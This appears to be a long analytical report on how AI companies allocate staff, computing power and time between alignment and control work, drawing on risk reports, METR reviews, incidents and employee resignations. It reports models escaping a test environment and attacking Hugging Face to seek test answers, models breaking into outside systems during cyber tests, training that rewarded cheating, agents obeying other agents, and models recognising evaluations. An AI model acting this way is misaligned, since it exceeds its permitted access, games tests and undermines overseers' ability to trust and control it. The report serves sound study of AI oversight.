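The widest gap is in governance, which covers risk culture, audit, board oversight and who makes decisions. Good governance requires no scientific breakthrough, and other industries have practised it for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues note that such arrangements help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety in other industries.

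Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also found a lack of numerical limits for failures of alignment or control. Protections against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped. Frameworks named specific filters or security measures against misuse, but typically offered open research directions for an AI that escapes human control.

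These scores measure documents against an ideal that no AI company has met. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also predate Anthropic's February revision, which dropped the unilateral pause but added risk reports and more outside review.

### What Anthropic's risk report argues

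In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. The argument for that rating uses all three kinds of reasoning. The table sorts the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) by kind.

| Kind of argument | What Anthropic claims |
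|---|---|
| Inability | Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Alignment | Known misalignment has a low expected harm; severe misalignment that is unknown and present in all situations is very unlikely |
| Control | Protections are likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts; they are "somewhat likely" to prevent it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive |

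Control research exists to address the case where a model has consistently bad aims and its developer doesn't know it. Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards for this case, and relies more on the claim that the case is very unlikely.

That claim rests on four weaker ones. Anthropic's alignment tests and experience with earlier models each make hidden misalignment "unlikely". The way Anthropic trained these models and experience with adversarially designed training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these pieces of evidence can justify more confidence than any one does, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two independent checks that each miss a fifth of bad models would together miss only one in 25. If a model can fool both by recognising that it is under test, they might still miss nearly a fifth. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its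 models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What METR concluded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

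If METR is right, the three-part argument for safety depends mainly on the models not yet being able to do enough damage. Better alignment tests or better monitors might each have made the case instead. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason with each more capable model, and the decisions about alignment and control that would have to replace it take time to produce results.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

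On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms for outside reviewers. Six METR staff would get company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis they published. The Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the arrangement.

Anthropic gave METR greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and let it state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This may well be true, but without the redacted evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

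METR also used its new access to check the risk report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. METR (2026) had been harsher about the same section of the February report, and did not think that report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

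### Sufficient for what?

These documents support part of what the critics claim. The companies treat good safeguards against misuse by people as sufficient for release, which seems reasonable because a perfectly obedient model could still help a terrorist. For misalignment, however, Anthropic's argument depends on claims about the model's tendencies as well as on protections around it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) similarly links the risk of weapons misuse to a developer's safeguards, and the risk of losing control to how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's internals, and whether it will hold the model back.

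In its policy, Anthropic also expects the standard of proof to rise. While the danger is merely plausible, the company can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm. At the automated-research threshold, it would have to consider whether AI systems had manipulated the evidence about their own safety. The documents show Anthropic treating its mix of limited capability, alignment evidence and safeguards as sufficient for current models. They don't show it treating safeguards as sufficient for any future model, or commit it to having better alignment methods before it builds one.

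The way the rules are written may still favour safeguards. A company can promise that a filter will be at least as robust as last year's, and check by attacking both. Anthropic similarly aims to become better at finding ways round its own protections than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. No comparable test exists for whether a model has good aims. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A manager who has to show compliance by a deadline can do so more reliably with a filter, much as the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example can raise test scores more reliably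 than curiosity.

Anthropic has already seen a rule distort its priorities in this way. Its first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. When the company extended the interval to six months in 2024, it explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods.

A policy can also counter commercial pressure. Since February, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and to report whether it meets them. Anthropic says it wants to create pressure for work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It is unusual for a company to say so directly that commercial incentives compete with some of its safety work. The goals are public targets rather than hard commitments, and Anthropic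 can change them, but it promises to try not to lower them simply because it has missed them.

### Policy and practice

A company's practice can fall short of even a strong written rule. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for eleven months. These classifiers are the kind of measurable safeguard that its policy describes most fully. The headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* list other lapses that the company reported, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose when practice departs from an earlier report, but it still deserves some credit for publishing these lapses, because a company that disclosed nothing would look safer.

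Outside review can uncover problems that a company's own checks miss. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

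Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to make such checks routine. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, which the paper recommends that leading companies adopt soon, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the top two levels, auditors would take much less on trust, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical means to carry out audits at either of the top two levels.

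Cotra worries about requiring audits too early, because an auditor can verify only a claim precise enough to be true or false. An auditor can confirm that a monitor was running on a given day, but confirming that a model is aligned would require an agreed way to measure alignment, which neither auditors nor companies have. Making audits compulsory before such methods exist could give companies even more reason to prioritise safeguards such as monitoring.

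Auditors could still check how a company divides its effort without solving that problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a company's staff, minutes of its decisions and records of how it allocates computing power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for ensuring that its Responsible Scaling Policy has sufficient resources, but the policy doesn't specify how much computing power or how many people that means.

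## How companies have allotted staff, computing power and time

AI companies do not regularly publish how they divide staff and computing power between kinds of safety work. Outsiders see part of this division only occasionally, when a broken promise, a change of research plan or an accident reveals it. Four such cases, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, help show how much of the division commercial pressure can explain.

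### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over those four years. Most of the team's work was long-term alignment research. In one study, it used a small model to supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that outperforms them.

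OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, as both its leaders left. Journalists reported that month that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

The two percentages may not refer to the same total. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in mid-2023, which would become a smaller share of its total as it bought more chips. But its computing power would have had to grow at least tenfold for 20% of the old total to be 2% or less of the new one. OpenAI also published no timetable, and might have meant to give the team little at first and much more later. The team closed too early for anyone to check this.

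Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and any chip that Superalignment used was unavailable for serving customers or training the next product. The team's research was unlikely to earn money soon, and in the economic models companies underfund that kind of work.

Personal conflict may also have played a part. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had compiled memos accusing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying, and the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Whatever its research topic, a team can lose resources when its leader falls out with the chief executive. Altman may also have doubted the value of the research. He told the New Yorker that much of traditional AI safety did not suit his outlook, though the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

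OpenAI's Superalignment team resembled Holmstrom and Milgrom's proposal to assign hard-to-measure work to separate people. Separation did not protect the team, because it still depended on the company's executives for chips. OpenAI had put a number on the computing power it promised the team, but nobody outside the company could check whether it was keeping the promise.

### The teams that followed

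OpenAI said in 2024 that it was spreading the Superalignment team's work through the rest of its research organisation. This could have helped, because alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate group would. It could also have subjected long-term work to the deadlines of the next release. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether the total effort rose or fell.

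The company closed or broke up several other teams with a part in safety.

| Team | Its work | What happened to it | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning AI more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 | The work would continue across the research organisation |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024 | Other departments absorbed the staff |
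| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic dangers and planning protections | Split among several teams by April 2025 | One advisory group would handle all safety governance |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Disbanded in February 2026 | Routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company |

Despite its name, Mission Alignment did not continue Superalignment's research. It had only about half a dozen members, and its closure is weak evidence of how much computing power alignment researchers had. OpenAI gave the team's head, Joshua Achiam, the new post of chief futurist. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that he had left the company by August.

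At the end of 2025, however, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, some months after dividing up that team's work. The company may have closed safety teams because it was unwilling to let safety staff have their own leaders and budget, or merely because it reorganised everything often. Comparing them with its product teams over the same years would help to tell these explanations apart, but the necessary records are not public.

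### A method that lost a comparison

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders and published its reasons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to an idea that a person would recognise, such as a mention of a weapon. Many researchers hoped that a list of these features would show what a model was computing.

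The team described its decision in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. It had tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe, a much simpler detector trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better and used little computing power. Adapting the autoencoders to chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

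The team therefore stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders but kept using them as a tool, partly because they helped find faults in datasets. It also suspected that the whole field had invested too much in autoencoders.

The simplest explanation for Google DeepMind's decision is a technical result. Commercial pressure would probably have led its rivals to make the same choice, but Anthropic, which sells a similar product, kept investing in closely related methods.

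Even so, usefulness influenced which result counted. A company can use a better detector of harmful requests straight away. A method that helped people understand a model but did not improve any detector would have failed the same test. That December, the team went further in this direction when it shifted its strategy towards partial methods and measurable substitute tasks.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

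In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

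Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no protections. The New York Times, which saw messages from the exchange, reported this in September, and Business Standard carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

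A Reuters investigation, published in AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), found similar complaints going back to before ChatGPT's release. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with executives and the board, and that some staff came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The complaints were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, not about models escaping. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work under strict access controls.

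OpenAI also missed signs of trouble during training and testing. Readers can use the technical report OpenAI published in August to compare most of these signs with the earlier emails.

| When, in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees thought monitoring during tests was inadequate | Executives kept to the schedule |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
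| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had compromised an internal service | The security team made repairs, and tests resumed two days later |
| 19 July | Another alert, after the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the attack the next day |

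Only the executives' reply to the emails clearly involved a release date. Poor coordination could explain the later mistakes just as well, since one team's observations did not reach the people who needed them. Familiarity may also have contributed, because staff who have seen several small escapes may stop finding them alarming. An OpenAI employee told TIME magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company tried to patch each one (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

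OpenAI already had the kind of protection the two employees wanted, but used it elsewhere. It monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents' work. The commercial versions of its models also had filters, restrictive instructions and, for some uses, a second model that reviewed risky actions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.

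The company had a technical reason for removing some of these protections. A filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack, which the test was meant to measure. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June those who received one let the test continue.

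The incident complicates the claim that commercial pressure favours control over alignment, because the two employees were asking for a control measure and the release schedule was a reason against it. A filter on ChatGPT lets OpenAI sell a product safely, whereas a monitor on an internal test mostly protects other people and brings in no revenue. If the Times's account is right, commercial pressure favoured safeguards on products over safeguards on research.

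Alignment had also failed. One training run that helped to produce the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which taught the model to cheat more. OpenAI found the pattern only when it reviewed the model's written reasoning after the attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed both weak security and careless training, according to the Chinese report *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied in the same report that the company takes every safety concern seriously but needs to improve faster.

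### What OpenAI changed in August

The incident took up time, staff and computing power at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, Fortune (2026) reported that month.

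OpenAI paused partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, where the rules already apply during development. OpenAI might therefore have had to slow down even without the incident. However, Altman said in July that the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

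The best figure for staff comes from one of Reuters's sources, who said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August. OpenAI says only that it redirected staff to "security, safety, and alignment", without saying how many went to each.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The 20% promised to Superalignment was a share of the whole company's computing power, so the two figures are not comparable. If monitored work took up a quarter of a company's computing power, monitoring it would require another 5% of the company's total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the incident had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power.

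OpenAI's plan of 26 August had four parts, and the technical report lists the measures under each.

| Part of the plan | Measures listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 14 | More isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | 3 | Wider coverage, and a rule that staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes |
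| Alignment | 13 | Better rewards for honesty, training agents to resist manipulation by other agents, and set points at which staff must intervene in training |
| Incident response | 4 | Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can restart it |

The order in which OpenAI acted is more informative than the number of measures it took, which is no better a guide to effort than a count of papers. OpenAI made new security rules and monitoring a condition of resuming research on its most capable models. Much of the alignment work took longer because it required new training tasks, such as ones that reward an agent for stopping when a task is impossible. This order fits a practical explanation, since a monitor works on a model that already exists.

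OpenAI did give alignment some priority. It wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest training run, and it moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems ahead of other work. Most of the alignment measures dealt with behaviour seen in the incident, such as cheating and obeying other agents. Such behaviour also makes a product less reliable. OpenAI said it still gave priority to general methods for unforeseen kinds of misalignment, but it did not commit a stated amount of staff or computing power to them.

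OpenAI faced as much competition in August as it had when executives reportedly refused to slow the tests. But the attack had since led Hugging Face to go to the police and set off an international debate, so OpenAI itself now had much more to gain from preventing another failure. In the terms of the economic models, the company's captured benefit from safety work had risen. This supports the argument that visible failures make companies spend more on safety, although the change came only after the harm was done.

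It is uncertain how long the effect will last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, but Axios pointed out that nothing guarantees a company will give itself enough time, which depends partly on market pressure. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that slowdowns at AI companies were a good but ad hoc first step, and that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing.

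### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

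Anthropic's six-week delay is for both a safeguard against theft of the model's weights and alignment work on how the model behaves. Progress on one does not solve the other. Anthropic has not said how it will divide the time between them or what standard either must meet, but it says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

The company also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a comment describing Amodei's essay on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). That may matter more than the delay, because the reassigned researchers can keep working on safety after training begins.

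Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Eli Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure is so low because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. Its researchers can use the time to find better methods, then recover most of the lost progress with the next model. A six-week product delay can therefore be commercially costly but have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

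Anthropic's other new measure may have a larger effect because it slows the process that produces each new model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

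Lifland's estimate does not measure what Anthropic achieves during the six weeks. If the company used that time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. Lifland's group also favours stopping AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate, so it compares the delay with a much more demanding alternative.

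Several motives could explain the decision. Amodei says that Anthropic wants to hold itself to a higher standard, and the company has given up revenue for safety before. Its reputation also helps it recruit. In the essay, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. If so, competition for staff can reward safety work that customers would not pay for.

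The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were misleading the public so openly, an employee would probably expose it. Neither had evidence about Anthropic's schedule.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. The rise gives no support to the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down, though it may have had other causes and so does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

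### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the company did | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Promised 20% of its computing power, reportedly gave 1–2%, then closed the team | Demand for chips from products; conflict between leaders; doubts about the research |
| Google DeepMind's autoencoders, 2025 | Moved researchers' effort to other methods | A poor test result; a preference for methods with practical uses |
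| OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Kept tests on schedule without extending its monitoring to them | Release dates; misjudged risk; poor coordination |
| OpenAI after the incident, 2026 | Paused some training, moved engineers to security and expanded monitoring and alignment training | The cost of a visible failure; its own rules for a more dangerous model |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Put off one training run by at least six weeks | Conviction; reputation with recruits; fear of theft; a convenient point in its schedule |

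Commercial pressure explains most in the two cases where OpenAI gave safety staff less than they had asked for or been promised. One group wanted computing power for long-term alignment research, and the other wanted monitoring of internal tests. The work was very different, but neither kind would have helped OpenAI sell anything soon. The cases therefore fit better with the claim that incentives favour work with early benefits than with the claim that they favour control work over alignment work.

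No company in these cases publicly chose between control and alignment. OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November increased both, and gave up time on their next models to do so. When staff complained about competing priorities, the conflict was also mostly between safety and speed. A company might still favour control when it divides a fixed safety budget, but an outsider could not tell without seeing that budget.

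The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Three of the five rows in the table concern OpenAI, which has had more leaks and public departures than its rivals. Google DeepMind appears only in a case that its own researchers chose to explain. Companies tend to announce decisions to give safety work more resources, while cuts tend to be revealed by former employees and journalists. A company that quietly halved or doubled its alignment staff might not appear in the table.

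Anthropic's delay should be easier to check than OpenAI's 2023 promise. METR's staff have new access inside Anthropic and may be able to see whether the computers reserved for pretraining were used for safety work, left idle or used to train something else. They may also be able to see whether security and alignment had improved by the time training began.

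## What employees say and how much influence they have

Employees see budgets, deadlines and internal arguments that outsiders do not. Several have described them in public, usually when resigning. Most say that their company moves too fast or takes too little care. They rarely say whether it should shift effort between control and alignment, so their accounts are better evidence of how much priority safety gets than of which kind of safety work a company chooses.

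### What people saw and what they concluded

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, as the company closed the Superalignment team he had co-led. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic with a public letter, which Gizmodo quoted. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years researching how to train models there and, before that, at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported his statement and his colleagues' replies in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. David Robinson left OpenAI in October and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. He had written the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

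| Who left | What they described from experience | What they concluded or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI | His team struggled to get computing power | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Constant pressure to "set aside what matters most" | Letting values govern actions is very hard |
| Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic | Models routinely recognise that they are being tested; Anthropic staff understand the dangers but feel locked in a race | Companies under pressure to race will cut corners |
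| Robinson, OpenAI | The company finds problems by trial and error, and hurries from launch to launch | Failures are certain to recur and will get bigger |

Leike's complaint is the only one in the table about a resource that executives allocate, and later press reports about the team's computing power support it. Sharma described a pressure that he said he had also seen in himself, but he did not name a decision that it had changed. Anthropic did not respond when Gizmodo asked about his departure.

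Coxon's warning was mostly about the future. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would start skipping steps in overseeing its models. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on pretraining, so he may have known little about how its safety teams divided their time.

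Coxon thought that people sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped them justify pushing ahead. In the economic models of racing, each firm speeds up because its rivals really are close behind. If staff overestimate their rivals, a company will race harder than its own interests require, and better information about competitors could slow it down without any new law.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, also blames competition. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that every leading company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. He may be right, but a handful of incidents at two companies is too little evidence to distinguish luck from better precautions.

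Robinson was much closer to decisions about releases. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the protections in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's "Culture Is Broken"* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". Trial and error works well when each error is small enough to repair, but Robinson argued that the errors grow with the systems' abilities. He cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

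Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). This is a safety-engineering approach, and it would apply equally to teams that train models and teams that monitor them. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and he did not accuse individuals of bad faith. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, which does not address the charge that its launches leave too little time for care.

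Some disputes concern a particular product. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had parted ways with an employee who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. Tech Brew drew attention to the timing, but timing alone does not show why she left. Her concerns fit poorly with the idea that commercial pressure always favours safeguards, because they were about a safeguard on a product the company wanted to sell.

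Departing staff have given very few figures. The most useful come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI-related safety issues and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. His figures do not show how many of the 30 had worked on alignment, safety evaluations or control.

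### Warnings from staff who stay

People still at Anthropic agreed with part of what Coxon said, which matters because critics who resign may have had other reasons to be unhappy. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

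Hubinger separately described today's models as low-risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. This is compatible with his 10% estimate if the risk is low mainly because today's models are not capable enough, as METR thought. That estimate is personal, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers would put it much lower. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is better evidence, because assessing alignment research is his job.

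Also speaking for himself, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his experience, more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, companies keep building even though their senior staff know about the risks.

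OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company would need powerful, aligned AI to defend infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he added that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness, and called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A senior scientist can therefore share the critics' concern and still think the company should build the technology.

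An older account suggests that concern about safety inside OpenAI was sincere. Scott Aaronson, an academic computer scientist who spent two years there, never found people privately laughing at those who took safety seriously. He admits in *Openness on OpenAI* that he mostly met people interested in safety, and he considers it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives. Sincere concern does not answer that question, because in the economic models a company can underinvest in safety even if everyone in it understands the danger.

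Some outsiders find it hard to accept that people raise alarms about AI while continuing to work on it. Newport called it "not okay" for people building AI to say publicly that it might kill billions. Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Coxon's resignation when The Next Web wrote about it. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. The executives accept that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong.

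### Speed, caution and the missing comparison

In these statements, employees discussed both control and alignment but did not weigh one against the other. Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into subjects including security, monitoring and alignment. Coxon worried about skipped steps in oversight. Hubinger and Marks said that alignment remains unsolved, but neither said that Anthropic had neglected it in favour of safeguards. They could believe that the company spends its safety budget well and that the problem is very hard.

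To learn how a company chooses between safety projects, one would need to hear from someone who saw two of them compete for the same researchers or computing power. That person might report that managers gave 20 engineers to a monitoring system and turned down a request for ten people to study whether a training method will work on more capable models. They would also need to give the managers' reasons, because the rejected project might have been a poor one.

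The lack of such accounts does not show that these conflicts are rare. Figures for staff and computing power are commercially sensitive, so it is safer for a former employee to say that a company's culture is broken than to reveal how chips were allocated. Disagreements about research methods may also seem too technical or too ordinary to justify a public resignation.

### The power of people who are hard to replace

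AI companies depend on a small number of researchers, which gives those researchers some control over their employers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies offered the most sought-after people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

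In the terms of the economic models, employees' willingness to leave over safety cuts raises the benefit a company captures from safety work. If cutting a $10 million safety project would make a company lose a researcher worth $50 million a year, the company has a reason to keep the project even if the research never improves a product. Amodei's claim that rivals take an interest in the practices that draw recruits away from them describes the same incentive in hiring.

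Curi's examples mostly concern politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

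The researchers' influence may be smaller than they think. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomes staff debate but its policy positions ultimately depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. Curi's sources say executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that companies that see some regulation as inevitable try to make the rules as favourable as possible. A company might therefore have supported the same bills without any pressure from its researchers.

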